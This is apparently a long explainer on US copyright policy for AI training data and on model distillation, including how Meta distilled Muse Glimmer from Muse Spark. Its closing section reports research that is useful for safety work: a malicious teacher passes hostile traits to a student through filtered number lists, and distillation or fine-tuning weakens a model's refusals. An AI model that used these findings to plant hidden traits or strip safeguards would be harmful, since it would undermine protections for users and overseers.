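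The main difference between the two countries is companies' exposure to lawsuits. Meta and DeepSeek both took books from Anna's Archive. As a result, Meta has spent years in litigation, been ordered to produce its engineers' records and faced a series of new plaintiffs. It could owe billions of dollars, and an American competitor has already paid $1.5 billion over similar conduct. DeepSeek described its use of the books in a research paper. Most of this contrast comes from statutory damages, class actions and discovery, which are not rules about training data.

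Premise 3 therefore needs rewording. American laboratories face a much larger legal risk than their Chinese rivals, but the premise poorly describes that risk as "restrictions" they "have to comply with". Neither judge in California stopped a company from training on books, and the most expensive liability so far came from acquiring pirated copies. Zuckerberg could best reply that uncertainty is itself a burden. A laboratory that buys every book can still lose a lawsuit if an author proves market dilution or a court reads *Ross* broadly, and it may not know the outcome for years. Chinese developers can mostly ignore that risk until they want American customers.

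## What Washington could change on training data, and who objects

Zuckerberg proposed no wording for a law, so a legislator who agreed with him would still have to choose an approach. Congress could leave fair use to the courts, write an exception for AI training into the Copyright Act, let owners opt out of that exception, set up licences, protect only developers of open-weight models, or override state laws on data. These options differ mainly in who would pay and how much.

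To compare them, suppose an American developer wants to train a model on a million in-copyright books without a licence, and the owners registered all of them in time to claim statutory damages. Buying the books at $20 each would cost $20 million, plus scanning. In October 2026, 231 authors alleged that Meta had done something similar, buying and scanning print books in 2025 to train Muse Spark under the name "Project Vellum" (PayAuthors, *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse*, 2026).

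### Leaving fair use to the courts

The Trump administration favours this option, though it has never been neutral about the outcome. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and did not mention copyright. In the speech launching the plan, President Trump said nobody could expect developers to pay for every book and article used to train a model, and that China did not do so.

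In March 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations to Congress. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged that others disagree and wanted the courts to decide. It also asked Congress to do nothing that would affect their decision. Taken literally, this request rules out both the kind of copyright exception Zuckerberg might like and the bills that authors want. The recommendations are not binding. The law firm Baker Botts says in *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the administration's stated belief gives developers "a degree of political cover" but lacks the force of law.

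On 1 September, three weeks after Zuckerberg's essay, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of a case between other parties, in the New York litigation against OpenAI. The text is available in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department argued that training a language model on copyrighted text is fair use, and that licence fees would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". Zuckerberg had made a similar argument, but the department was clearer that the problem is enforcement. It also called Chhabria's reasoning on market harm in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

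The filing would help developers only with claims about training. The department treated collecting data and producing outputs as separate steps and took no position on them. A developer that got its books from a pirate library could still lose over how it collected them, as Anthropic did. Judge Sidney Stein, who has the case, is also free to disagree with the government.

If the developer with a million books bought and scanned them and the courts followed Alsup, it would owe nothing beyond the $20 million. Some rights holders think even buying and scanning is unlawful. Keith Kupferschmid, who runs the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, argues that the permission to scan rests on a single trial court that ignored binding precedent (summarized in Copyhype, 2026). If he is right, or if the owners prove market dilution, damages would start at $750 million. At Anthropic's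 rate of $3,000 per work, a million pirated copies would cost $3 billion.

### An exception for training, as in Japan and Singapore

A statutory exception would replace much of this uncertainty with a rule. Japan has had one since January 2019. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone use a work to the extent necessary if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel counts as enjoying it in this sense, but using software to extract patterns from its words does not. The article covers commercial developers, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

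The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, for example, a developer may not simply copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer also loses the protection if it trains a model to reproduce the expression of particular works, because it then has a second purpose that does involve enjoyment.

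Singapore's more precise exception, in section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes training, and a contract cannot override it. But the developer must have lawful access to the work and may not use the copies for anything else. If it took the work from a blatantly infringing website, the exception applies only if it did not know this and could not reasonably have known.

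Under either law, a developer that bought the million books would pay $20 million and owe the authors nothing for training, even if the model wrote novels that competed with theirs. It could still be liable if the model reproduced passages from the books. Singapore's law would not protect a developer that knowingly used pirated books from LibGen. Japan's does not explicitly require lawful access, but under the 2024 guidance, developers who knowingly collect from pirate sites are more likely to be liable for what their models later produce. If Congress copied Singapore's law, American laboratories could still face the claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

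A new exception would probably not end Meta's pending cases either, unless Congress made it retroactive. Congress would also have to consider the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, which confines copyright exceptions to "certain special cases" that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Publishers would argue that selling training licences is now part of normal exploitation.

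No such exception was pending in Congress when the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, published the latest version of *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) on 17 November. The report lists five proposals on copyright and training, all of which would make the rules stricter for developers.

### An exception with an opt-out, as in the European Union

The European Union's compromise is Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and other data, for any purpose, including commercial ones. The developer needs lawful access to the material and may keep copies only as long as the analysis requires. Copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in machine-readable form for online material. They cannot opt out of Article 3, a separate exception for research organizations.

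Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of the model's training data. Under the act's preamble, the opt-out requirement applies no matter where the company trained the model. Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the act's paperwork, but not from these two requirements.

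If the owners of 400,000 of the million books opted out, the developer could train on the other 600,000 for $12 million and would have to negotiate for the rest or leave them out. The opted-out books would probably be the more valuable ones, since large publishers are the most likely to opt out. Penguin Random House started printing a reservation of rights on its copyright pages in 2024, though lawyers dispute whether a printed sentence counts as machine-readable.

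Open weights make an opt-out harder to apply. The developer can leave a book out of the training data for its next model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. An American law would need a cut-off date, after which an opt-out would apply only to later models.

### Licences

A compulsory licence lets anyone use a work by paying a rate set under the law, and the owner cannot refuse. The United States already has such licences for some uses of sound recordings. With collective licensing, many owners appoint one organization to negotiate and collect fees for them, as songwriters do when their songs are broadcast. Owners can usually decline to join.

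The White House suggested that Congress consider the second kind. Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, so owners who agree on a price together risk breaking it unless Congress exempts them. But the White House added that such a law should not address when a licence is required. A developer confident of its fair-use defence could then refuse to pay, so the owners' bargaining power would still depend on the courts.

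The Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, also prefers voluntary licences. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It said that courts may count market dilution as a harm, and that the commercial use of huge collections of copyrighted works to produce competing works exceeds the established limits of fair use, especially when the developer obtained the collections illegally. It had practical and principled reservations about compulsory licences and making owners opt out, and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

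The office issued this report as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon. The next day, the administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, and she sued, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Supreme Court left her in office on 30 June 2026. *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, pointed out that she could now publish a final version, which might carry some weight with courts and Congress. In mid-November the Congressional Research Service was still citing the pre-publication text.

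In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins arranged a three-year training licence for some of its nonfiction at $5,000 per title, with half going to the author. At that price, licensing a million books would cost the developer $5 billion, though an average book would presumably fetch less. A compulsory rate of $50 per book would reduce the total to $50 million.

Meta told the Copyright Office in 2023 that any fair royalty would be incredibly small, because no single work matters much to a model. It was arguing against licensing, since finding millions of owners would cost more than they would receive. But if Meta was right about the royalty, the fees would hardly hold American laboratories back. A compulsory licence with a central payment office would also remove most of the cost of finding owners. The Congressional Research Service notes that scholars disagree about whether collective organizations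 could manage this for training data.

The Justice Department objects to fees for a different reason: it fears that only the largest companies could afford them, leaving an oligopoly. This is a reasonable worry about university laboratories and start-ups that publish open weights, but a weak argument for relieving Meta of fees. Meta planned capital spending of at least $130 billion for 2026, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Even the $5 billion bill would be less than 4 percent of that.

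### A rule for open-weight developers only

Congress could also let developers train on copyrighted works if they publish the resulting weights. This fits Zuckerberg's stated goal better than a general exception would. It also has some appeal on fairness grounds, because the public would get a free model in return for the use of its books. The Congressional Research Service lists no proposal of this kind.

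The developer in the example would pay only the $20 million for the books, provided it released the model. A competitor that trained on the same books and sold only access would have to rely on fair use. The exception is harder to apply to a company that does both, such as one that trains a large closed model on the books, distils a small one from it and publishes only the small one, as Meta did in August. If the exception covered the large model too, any company could qualify by giving away something minor. But an exception limited to the small model would not have protected Meta when it trained Muse Spark.

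Authors would also gain little from the condition. Using a model to flood the market with romance novels does the same damage whether its weights are open or closed. With open weights, the developer also can't add a filter later or cut off a user who extracts passages from a book.

### Overriding state laws

In the same March framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

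This would do very little for the developer with a million books. Copyright law is already federal, so the developer would still owe the authors the same amount. It might no longer have to publish the summary of training data that California requires, in which case authors would lose the evidence the summary gives them. Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* reports that only a handful of states have laws requiring such summaries.

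Earlier attempts to override state AI laws failed. House Republicans tried to add an override to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

Two smaller changes might do more for American laboratories. The White House asked Congress to fund the release of federal datasets in a form suited to AI training, which would add training data without taking anything from authors. Congress could also lower statutory damages, which account for much of the extra legal risk American laboratories face, and leave the rest of copyright law as it is. Courts can already award as little as $200 per work when an infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. At that rate, damages for a million books would fall from at least $750 million to $200 million.

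### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly proposed the opposite of what Zuckerberg asked for. Of the proposals in the table, only the Great American AI Act would loosen any rule, and it would not affect copyright.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (S. 2455, H.R. 7209) | Let copyright owners subpoena training records to see whether a developer used their works | Pending in the Senate since July 2025 and in the House since January 2026 |
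| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they trained on | Pending in the Senate since February 2026 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | Let individuals sue over the use of their personal data or copyrighted works | Pending in the Senate since July 2025 |
| COPIED Media Act (S. 1396) | Create liability for training on some copyrighted material | Pending in the Senate since April 2025 |
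| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Create liability for training on copyrighted material, among many other things | Discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn |
| Great American AI Act | Override state AI laws for three years | Draft of June 2026, not enacted |

The TRAIN and CLEAR acts would not change fair use, so training that is lawful today would remain lawful, but they would make lawsuits easier to start. A developer that failed to give notice under the CLEAR Act would have to pay a $5,000 fine to the Copyright Office, plus the owner's legal fees, even if its use of the work did not infringe. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* compares this to a bounty. If a developer used a million books, the two bills together would give every owner the evidence that Chinese authors struggle to get.

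None of these proposals was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Republicans are divided over how to protect creators, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) suggested that the next Congress might be the first to take up a comprehensive law, but could equally keep waiting for the courts.

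### What rights holders say, and the replies

No author, publisher, news organization or record company appears to have answered Zuckerberg's August request by name. The analyst Nick Patience noted the request the day the essay was published and remarked that Meta had tied its strategy to a policy outcome it does not control. In *Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed Zuckerberg's support for open models but did not discuss training data.

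Rights holders wrote to Zuckerberg in October about a separate matter, Meta's new commercial terms. *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, wanted a public answer from him on the terms and what they allow Meta to scrape. The Copyright Alliance (2026) also issued a statement on the terms. The objections to looser rules on training data come from other disputes and were not replies to Zuckerberg.

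Many authors object that nobody asked their permission to train AI on their work. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate hearing in July 2025 that when he learned an AI system could produce storylines like his, he felt that someone had stolen everything he had ever created. At the same hearing, the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". Developers have a good answer to Baldacci, because copyright protects a novel's words and generally not its style or basic plot, but that doesn't address Pritt's accusation, which was about how the companies got the books.

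News organizations worry more about losing readers. The New York Times argues that OpenAI's products are substitutes for its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The Justice Department replied that licence fees would mainly subsidize "old mainstream media companies", while language models help small publishers compete with them. That may be true, but it concerns who deserves the money, and the Times could still be losing readers. The evidence for such losses is contested. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies after the company pointed out that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this.

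Record companies mostly want disclosure and payment. Ken Doroshow, chief lawyer of the Recording Industry Association of America, supported the CLEAR Act because creators "deserve to know when and how their works are used" (quoted in Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The industry can also show that licensing works for music. In late 2025 Universal settled its suit against the song generator Udio, Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno, and both settlements included a licence. A general copyright exception for training would have removed most of Udio's and Suno's reason to sign. Developers can reply that books are harder to license, because three companies control most recorded music while the rights to a million books may belong to hundreds of thousands of people.

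Advocates of open models add that a developer who gives a model away earns nothing from each use and so has no income to share with authors. This argument is persuasive for a university or a small non-profit, but less so for a company that publishes weights as part of a larger business. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter in support of open weights, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that copyright liability would kill or badly hamper the development of AI models. That prediction now looks doubtful, since American developers have built much stronger models since then while facing more than a hundred lawsuits.

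Rights holders can also point to Hong Kong, whose government rejected an exception for AI training in July 2026, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported growing opposition in Australia to a proposal on AI and copyright. Developers can cite Japan and Singapore as precedents for looser rules. Because foreign governments have not settled on one rule, Congress could find a precedent for almost any approach.

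## What distillation is and how Muse Glimmer was made with it

Zuckerberg's second request was that the United States protect distillation, in which one model, called the student, learns by imitating another, called the teacher. Developers usually do this to save money, because a large model is expensive to run and a student a fraction of its size can often do much of the same work.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

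The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google. Other researchers had trained small models to imitate large ones as early as 2006, but Hinton and his colleagues worked out the version that developers still build on. They pointed out that a trained model's output contains useful information beyond its best guess. A model that sorts pictures may give a BMW a very low probability of being a garbage truck, but a far lower probability of being a carrot. These small probabilities show which things resemble each other, and a student model can learn from them.

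A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add to 1. T is the temperature, which is 1 unless the developer changes it. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together.

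Suppose a text begins "She poured herself a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 1.

| Token | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Target in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1 |
| coffee | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0 |
| water | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the only right answer is the word that actually came next in the text, say "tea", so "coffee" and "water" count as equally wrong. From the teacher's probabilities, the student learns that "coffee" is a reasonable alternative and nearly three times as likely as "water". Without a teacher, the model would have to learn this from many other sentences about drinks.

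To train the student, the developer needs a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The teacher's probability for token i is pᵢ, the student's is qᵢ, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

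A student might swap the teacher's probabilities for coffee and water, giving tea 0.84, coffee 0.04 and water 0.11. It would score the same as the teacher if judged only on the correct answer, "tea". Ordinary training would raise the probability of tea and lower the other two. But the student's divergence from the teacher is about 0.07, and training to reduce it would raise coffee, lower water and leave tea unchanged.

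Hinton and his colleagues combined the two kinds of training. In current notation, the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is:

L = α · H(y, q) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p⁽ᵀ⁾ ‖ q⁽ᵀ⁾)

The correct answer is y, and the cross-entropy H(y, q) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives y at temperature 1. The superscript T marks probabilities computed at temperature T. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the correct answer counts relative to the teacher's probabilities. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures, which shrinks by roughly that factor. In the example, the student's error on coffee and water adds 0.07 to the divergence term at temperature 1 and about 0.18 at temperature 2 (before the weighting by α), so a higher temperature gives the less likely tokens more weight in training.

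One of their experiments shows how much a small network can learn from these probabilities. A large network that read handwritten digits made 67 errors on a standard test of 10,000. A small network made 146 errors when they trained it in the ordinary way and 74 when they distilled it from the large one. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted one setting to offset its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits, such as an 8 that looked a little like a 3.

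Distillation can also reduce the amount of training data a model needs. In a speech recognition experiment, a model trained in the ordinary way on 3 percent of the data correctly identified 44.5 percent of the sounds in the test. A model trained on the same 3 percent with a teacher's probabilities identified 57 percent, close to the 58.9 percent for a model trained on all the data.

### Variants and the access they require

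The method above is logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Developers normally need the teacher's weights for this, or help from whoever has them. It also works best if both models divide text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface has offered up to 20. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that part of a closed model's weights could be recovered from such probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make this harder.

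Output distillation uses only the teacher's written answers. In 2016, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush used it for machine translation, training a student on the teacher's finished translations. The method became popular in 2023, after researchers at Stanford collected 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500. The researchers used this data to train Alpaca, a chatbot based on one of Meta's Llama models, for less than $100 more. Anyone with a customer account can collect answers this way.

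A written answer contains less information than a set of probabilities, because it shows only the token the teacher happened to choose. A developer can partly make up for this by asking the same question many times. If it asked the teacher in the example to finish the sentence 100 times, it would get about 84 teas, 11 coffees and 4 waters, which is nearly the full distribution. This is impractical for every token of a long text, but it shows that withholding the probabilities makes copying more expensive without preventing it.

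Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student can train on these reasoning traces. In the best-known example, from January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from its R1 project, most of them reasoning traces, to train students based on open-weight Qwen and Llama models. This only works if the teacher shows its reasoning. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could read its traces in full. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and shows customers a summary instead. Customers can still ask for a worked solution, which is less detailed but often useful.

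These variants have a common weakness when the student trains only on text that somebody else wrote. The teacher rarely makes the student's mistakes, so the student gets little practice in recovering from them. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write its own answers, which the teacher then grades token by token. The blog post *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL* gives the objective, which in simpler notation is:

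L(θ) = Eₓ E_y [ Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ qₖ) ]

The student's weights are θ, x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, and E is an average over prompts or answers. The distributions pₖ and qₖ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the k-th token of the answer, given everything before it. The method resembles reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and earns a reward for success, often a single reward for the whole answer. Here, the teacher gives feedback on every token. The research notes *VIBE RESEARCH* trace the recent interest in the method to an article by Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company.

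In on-policy distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to text that the student wrote. Customers of closed models generally can't get these probabilities. They could instead ask a closed model to mark or correct the student's answers in words, which is a cruder form of the same feedback.

| Variant | What the student trains on | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | Teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | The weights, or the owner's help |
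| Output distillation | Teacher's written answers | A customer account |
| Reasoning traces | Teacher's written steps towards an answer | A customer account, if the teacher displays its reasoning |
| On-policy distillation | Student's own attempts, graded by the teacher token by token | The weights, or the owner's help |

A company that wants to distil a rival's closed model is therefore mostly limited to the model's answers and whatever reasoning the rival displays. If the teacher is an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can use every variant in the table.

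### How Meta trained Muse Glimmer

Meta owned the teacher, Muse Spark, so it had all the access it wanted. At the launch, Meta described the training in three short paragraphs, which the South African news site IT-Online reproduced. It said it used logit distillation in the first phase and on-policy distillation in the last. A technical report dated 26 October, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) by Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed and colleagues at Meta, confirms both and gives the details.

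Muse Glimmer uses about 1.8 billion of its 30 billion parameters to process images. Meta hasn't said which version of Muse Spark was the teacher. The version Meta released in October has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. If the teacher was about that size, it was about 27 times as large as Muse Glimmer.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, usually takes most of the computing power. During Muse Spark's pre-training, Meta saved the model's scores for the 256 most likely next tokens at each position in the text. Meta then trained Muse Glimmer to match those scores. This saved computation and storage, because Meta did not have to run Muse Spark over the text a second time and kept scores for only about one in 800 of the 202,048 tokens in the vocabulary.

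Keeping only the top 256 scores also gives the student a false picture of the less likely tokens, and it may learn that some of them never occur. To fix this, Meta trained the student on the teacher's scores for the first 95 percent of pre-training and on the actual text for the last 5 percent, switching α in the formula above from 0 to 1. For Llama 4, Meta had mixed the two signals throughout.

During that last 5 percent, Meta saved 84 intermediate versions of the model. It averaged the weights of the final version with those of three earlier ones, and the averaged model predicted text better than the final version alone.

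Mid-training had two phases:

- In the first, Meta added specialist material and synthetic data, which is text that a model has produced. The synthetic data included reasoning traces and worked solutions to problems.
- In the second, it extended the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 32,000 tokens to 128,000. It also added examples of an AI agent using tools. Meta stopped using the teacher's probabilities here because it found them less reliable on this kind of material.

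Post-training turned the result into a usable assistant. Meta first trained it on examples written by people and by models. Many were records of Muse Spark working through a task, including its reasoning, tool use and final answer. Meta took these records from the teacher's own reinforcement learning and kept only those that earned a high enough reward. It preferred records from later in that training, when Muse Spark was more capable. It also discarded any that revealed the teacher's name, so that Muse Glimmer would not identify itself as Muse Spark.

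Meta then used on-policy distillation, in which Muse Spark graded Muse Glimmer's attempts, followed by reinforcement learning. Meta found that the model consistently did better after reinforcement learning if on-policy distillation came first. For a model of this size, the combination also beat reinforcement learning alone.

Meta used AI to build much of the practice material. It generated imaginary people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, appointments and messages, and had an agent carry out tasks for them. It then removed records in which the agent failed or made things up. When the agent succeeded despite a bad step, Meta kept the record but did not train on that step.

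So Meta used every variant in the table, including the two that need access to the teacher's probabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) summarized the process as training on data that Muse Spark generated, which is accurate for much of the later training. In pre-training, however, Muse Spark supplied only the probabilities, and the text consisted of web pages, code, mathematics and other material up to 4 January 2026.

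Meta still needed training data to distill Muse Glimmer, which matters for Zuckerberg's other request. The student model had to be trained on text similar to the text used to train its teacher. If some of the student's text was copyrighted, copying it raises the same fair-use question for Muse Glimmer as for any other model.

### How Muse Glimmer compares with similar models

The table shows some of Meta's scores for Muse Glimmer and its two rivals, Gemma and Qwen, including those from most of the tests where Muse Glimmer trailed by a wide margin. All scores are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating. Higher is better on every test.

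| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSearchQA (online research) | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
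| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| TerminalBench 2.1 (command-line work) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 953 | 811 | 1141 |

Muse Glimmer is best at using tools and handling long documents. It slightly trails both Qwen and Gemma on the two tests that depend most on specialist knowledge. Qwen is well ahead at operating a computer, command-line work and professional tasks, which matter for a model that Meta built for agents. In October Meta added two multilingual tests, and Muse Glimmer led on both. Its larger lead was on multilingual agent tasks, where it scored 60.4 against 45.0 for Qwen and 37.5 for Gemma.

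Raschka noted, however, that Muse Glimmer was slightly behind Qwen on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests that Meta does not run.

To fit the model on a personal computer, Meta also stored each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. This shrank the language model from 55.7 gigabytes to less than 20. Meta says average accuracy on 15 tests fell by 0.2 percent in the larger of the two compressed versions and by 1 percent in the smaller.

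These scores don't show how much distillation contributed. To measure that, Meta would have to publish results for the same model trained without a teacher. The comparison also leaves out Muse Spark, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the student kept. Other research gives a better idea of both.

### How much ability passes to the student

DeepSeek's R1 paper has one of the clearest comparisons of training with and without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. Trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Trained on R1's reasoning traces, it solved 72.6 percent. R1 itself, which is about 20 times as large, solved 79.8 percent. The distilled model trailed R1 by more on a test of graduate-level science, scoring 62.1 percent to R1's 71.5 percent.

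On-policy distillation can do better still. Alibaba's researchers compared it with reinforcement learning in their 2025 report on Qwen3. Both methods started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on a teacher's answers and scored 55 percent on the same competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. *Muse Glimmer 30B* cites two studies from 2026 that also found the method more efficient than ordinary training on fixed examples.

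Distillation sometimes takes very few examples. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the competition rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the traces probably trained Qwen to work longer and check its steps, using mathematics it had already learned. If so, the gain depended partly on Qwen's existing ability, and a developer with a weak model should expect less from the same traces.

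Distillation transfers facts less easily than style or method. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this in 2023 with student models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the students were as good as ChatGPT, because the students had picked up its confident, well-organized style. But the students had hardly improved on factual questions about subjects their training examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that building a better base model would help more than imitating a closed one. Reasoning traces have since made imitation much more effective in mathematics and programming, where a good method helps a lot. The finding on facts has held up better, because a student cannot learn a fact from answers that never mention it.

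A student model's size also limits what it can learn from its teacher. Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from the long traces of the strongest teachers. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found a similar effect in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers of up to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse.

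The Apple researchers also worked out when distillation saves money. It beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will teach several students, as long as the budget for the student isn't too large. If a company would have to train a teacher for a single student, it should usually spend the money on training the student directly. Meta already had a teacher, because it had built Muse Spark to sell access to it. A company that distils a rival's model has a further advantage, since the rival has paid for the teacher.

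### Unwanted traits and lost safeguards

A student can also acquire traits that its developer did not intend. Some are visible in the text, such as the teacher's name, and a developer can filter them out, as Meta did. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a trait that was not visible. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

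More worrying traits passed in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for a student with a normal teacher.

The effect mostly disappeared, however, when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's output pulls it towards the other in every respect, including those unrelated to the text. Muse Glimmer differs from Muse Spark in size and started from its own weights, so the experiment gives little reason to expect hidden traits in it. The same applies when a company trains its own base model on a rival's answers. But a student can still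 learn any bias or bad habit that shows in the teacher's text, and logit distillation gives it much more to learn from than lists of numbers do.

A student model does not automatically become as cautious as its teacher, and distillation may make it less cautious than it was before. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the students DeepSeek distilled from R1 were less safe than the same models before distillation, which their developers had trained to refuse dangerous requests. One reason is probably that DeepSeek selected its reasoning examples mainly for correct answers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can also weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless.

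A developer can counter this by distilling safe behaviour on purpose. Meta gave Muse Spark detailed privacy instructions, recorded how it handled messages and appointments, deleted the instructions from the records, and trained Muse Glimmer on the records. Muse Glimmer learned to act as if it had the instructions. Meta used a similar process to teach it to ignore commands that attackers hide in web pages or emails, then reinforced both habits with rewards and penalties.

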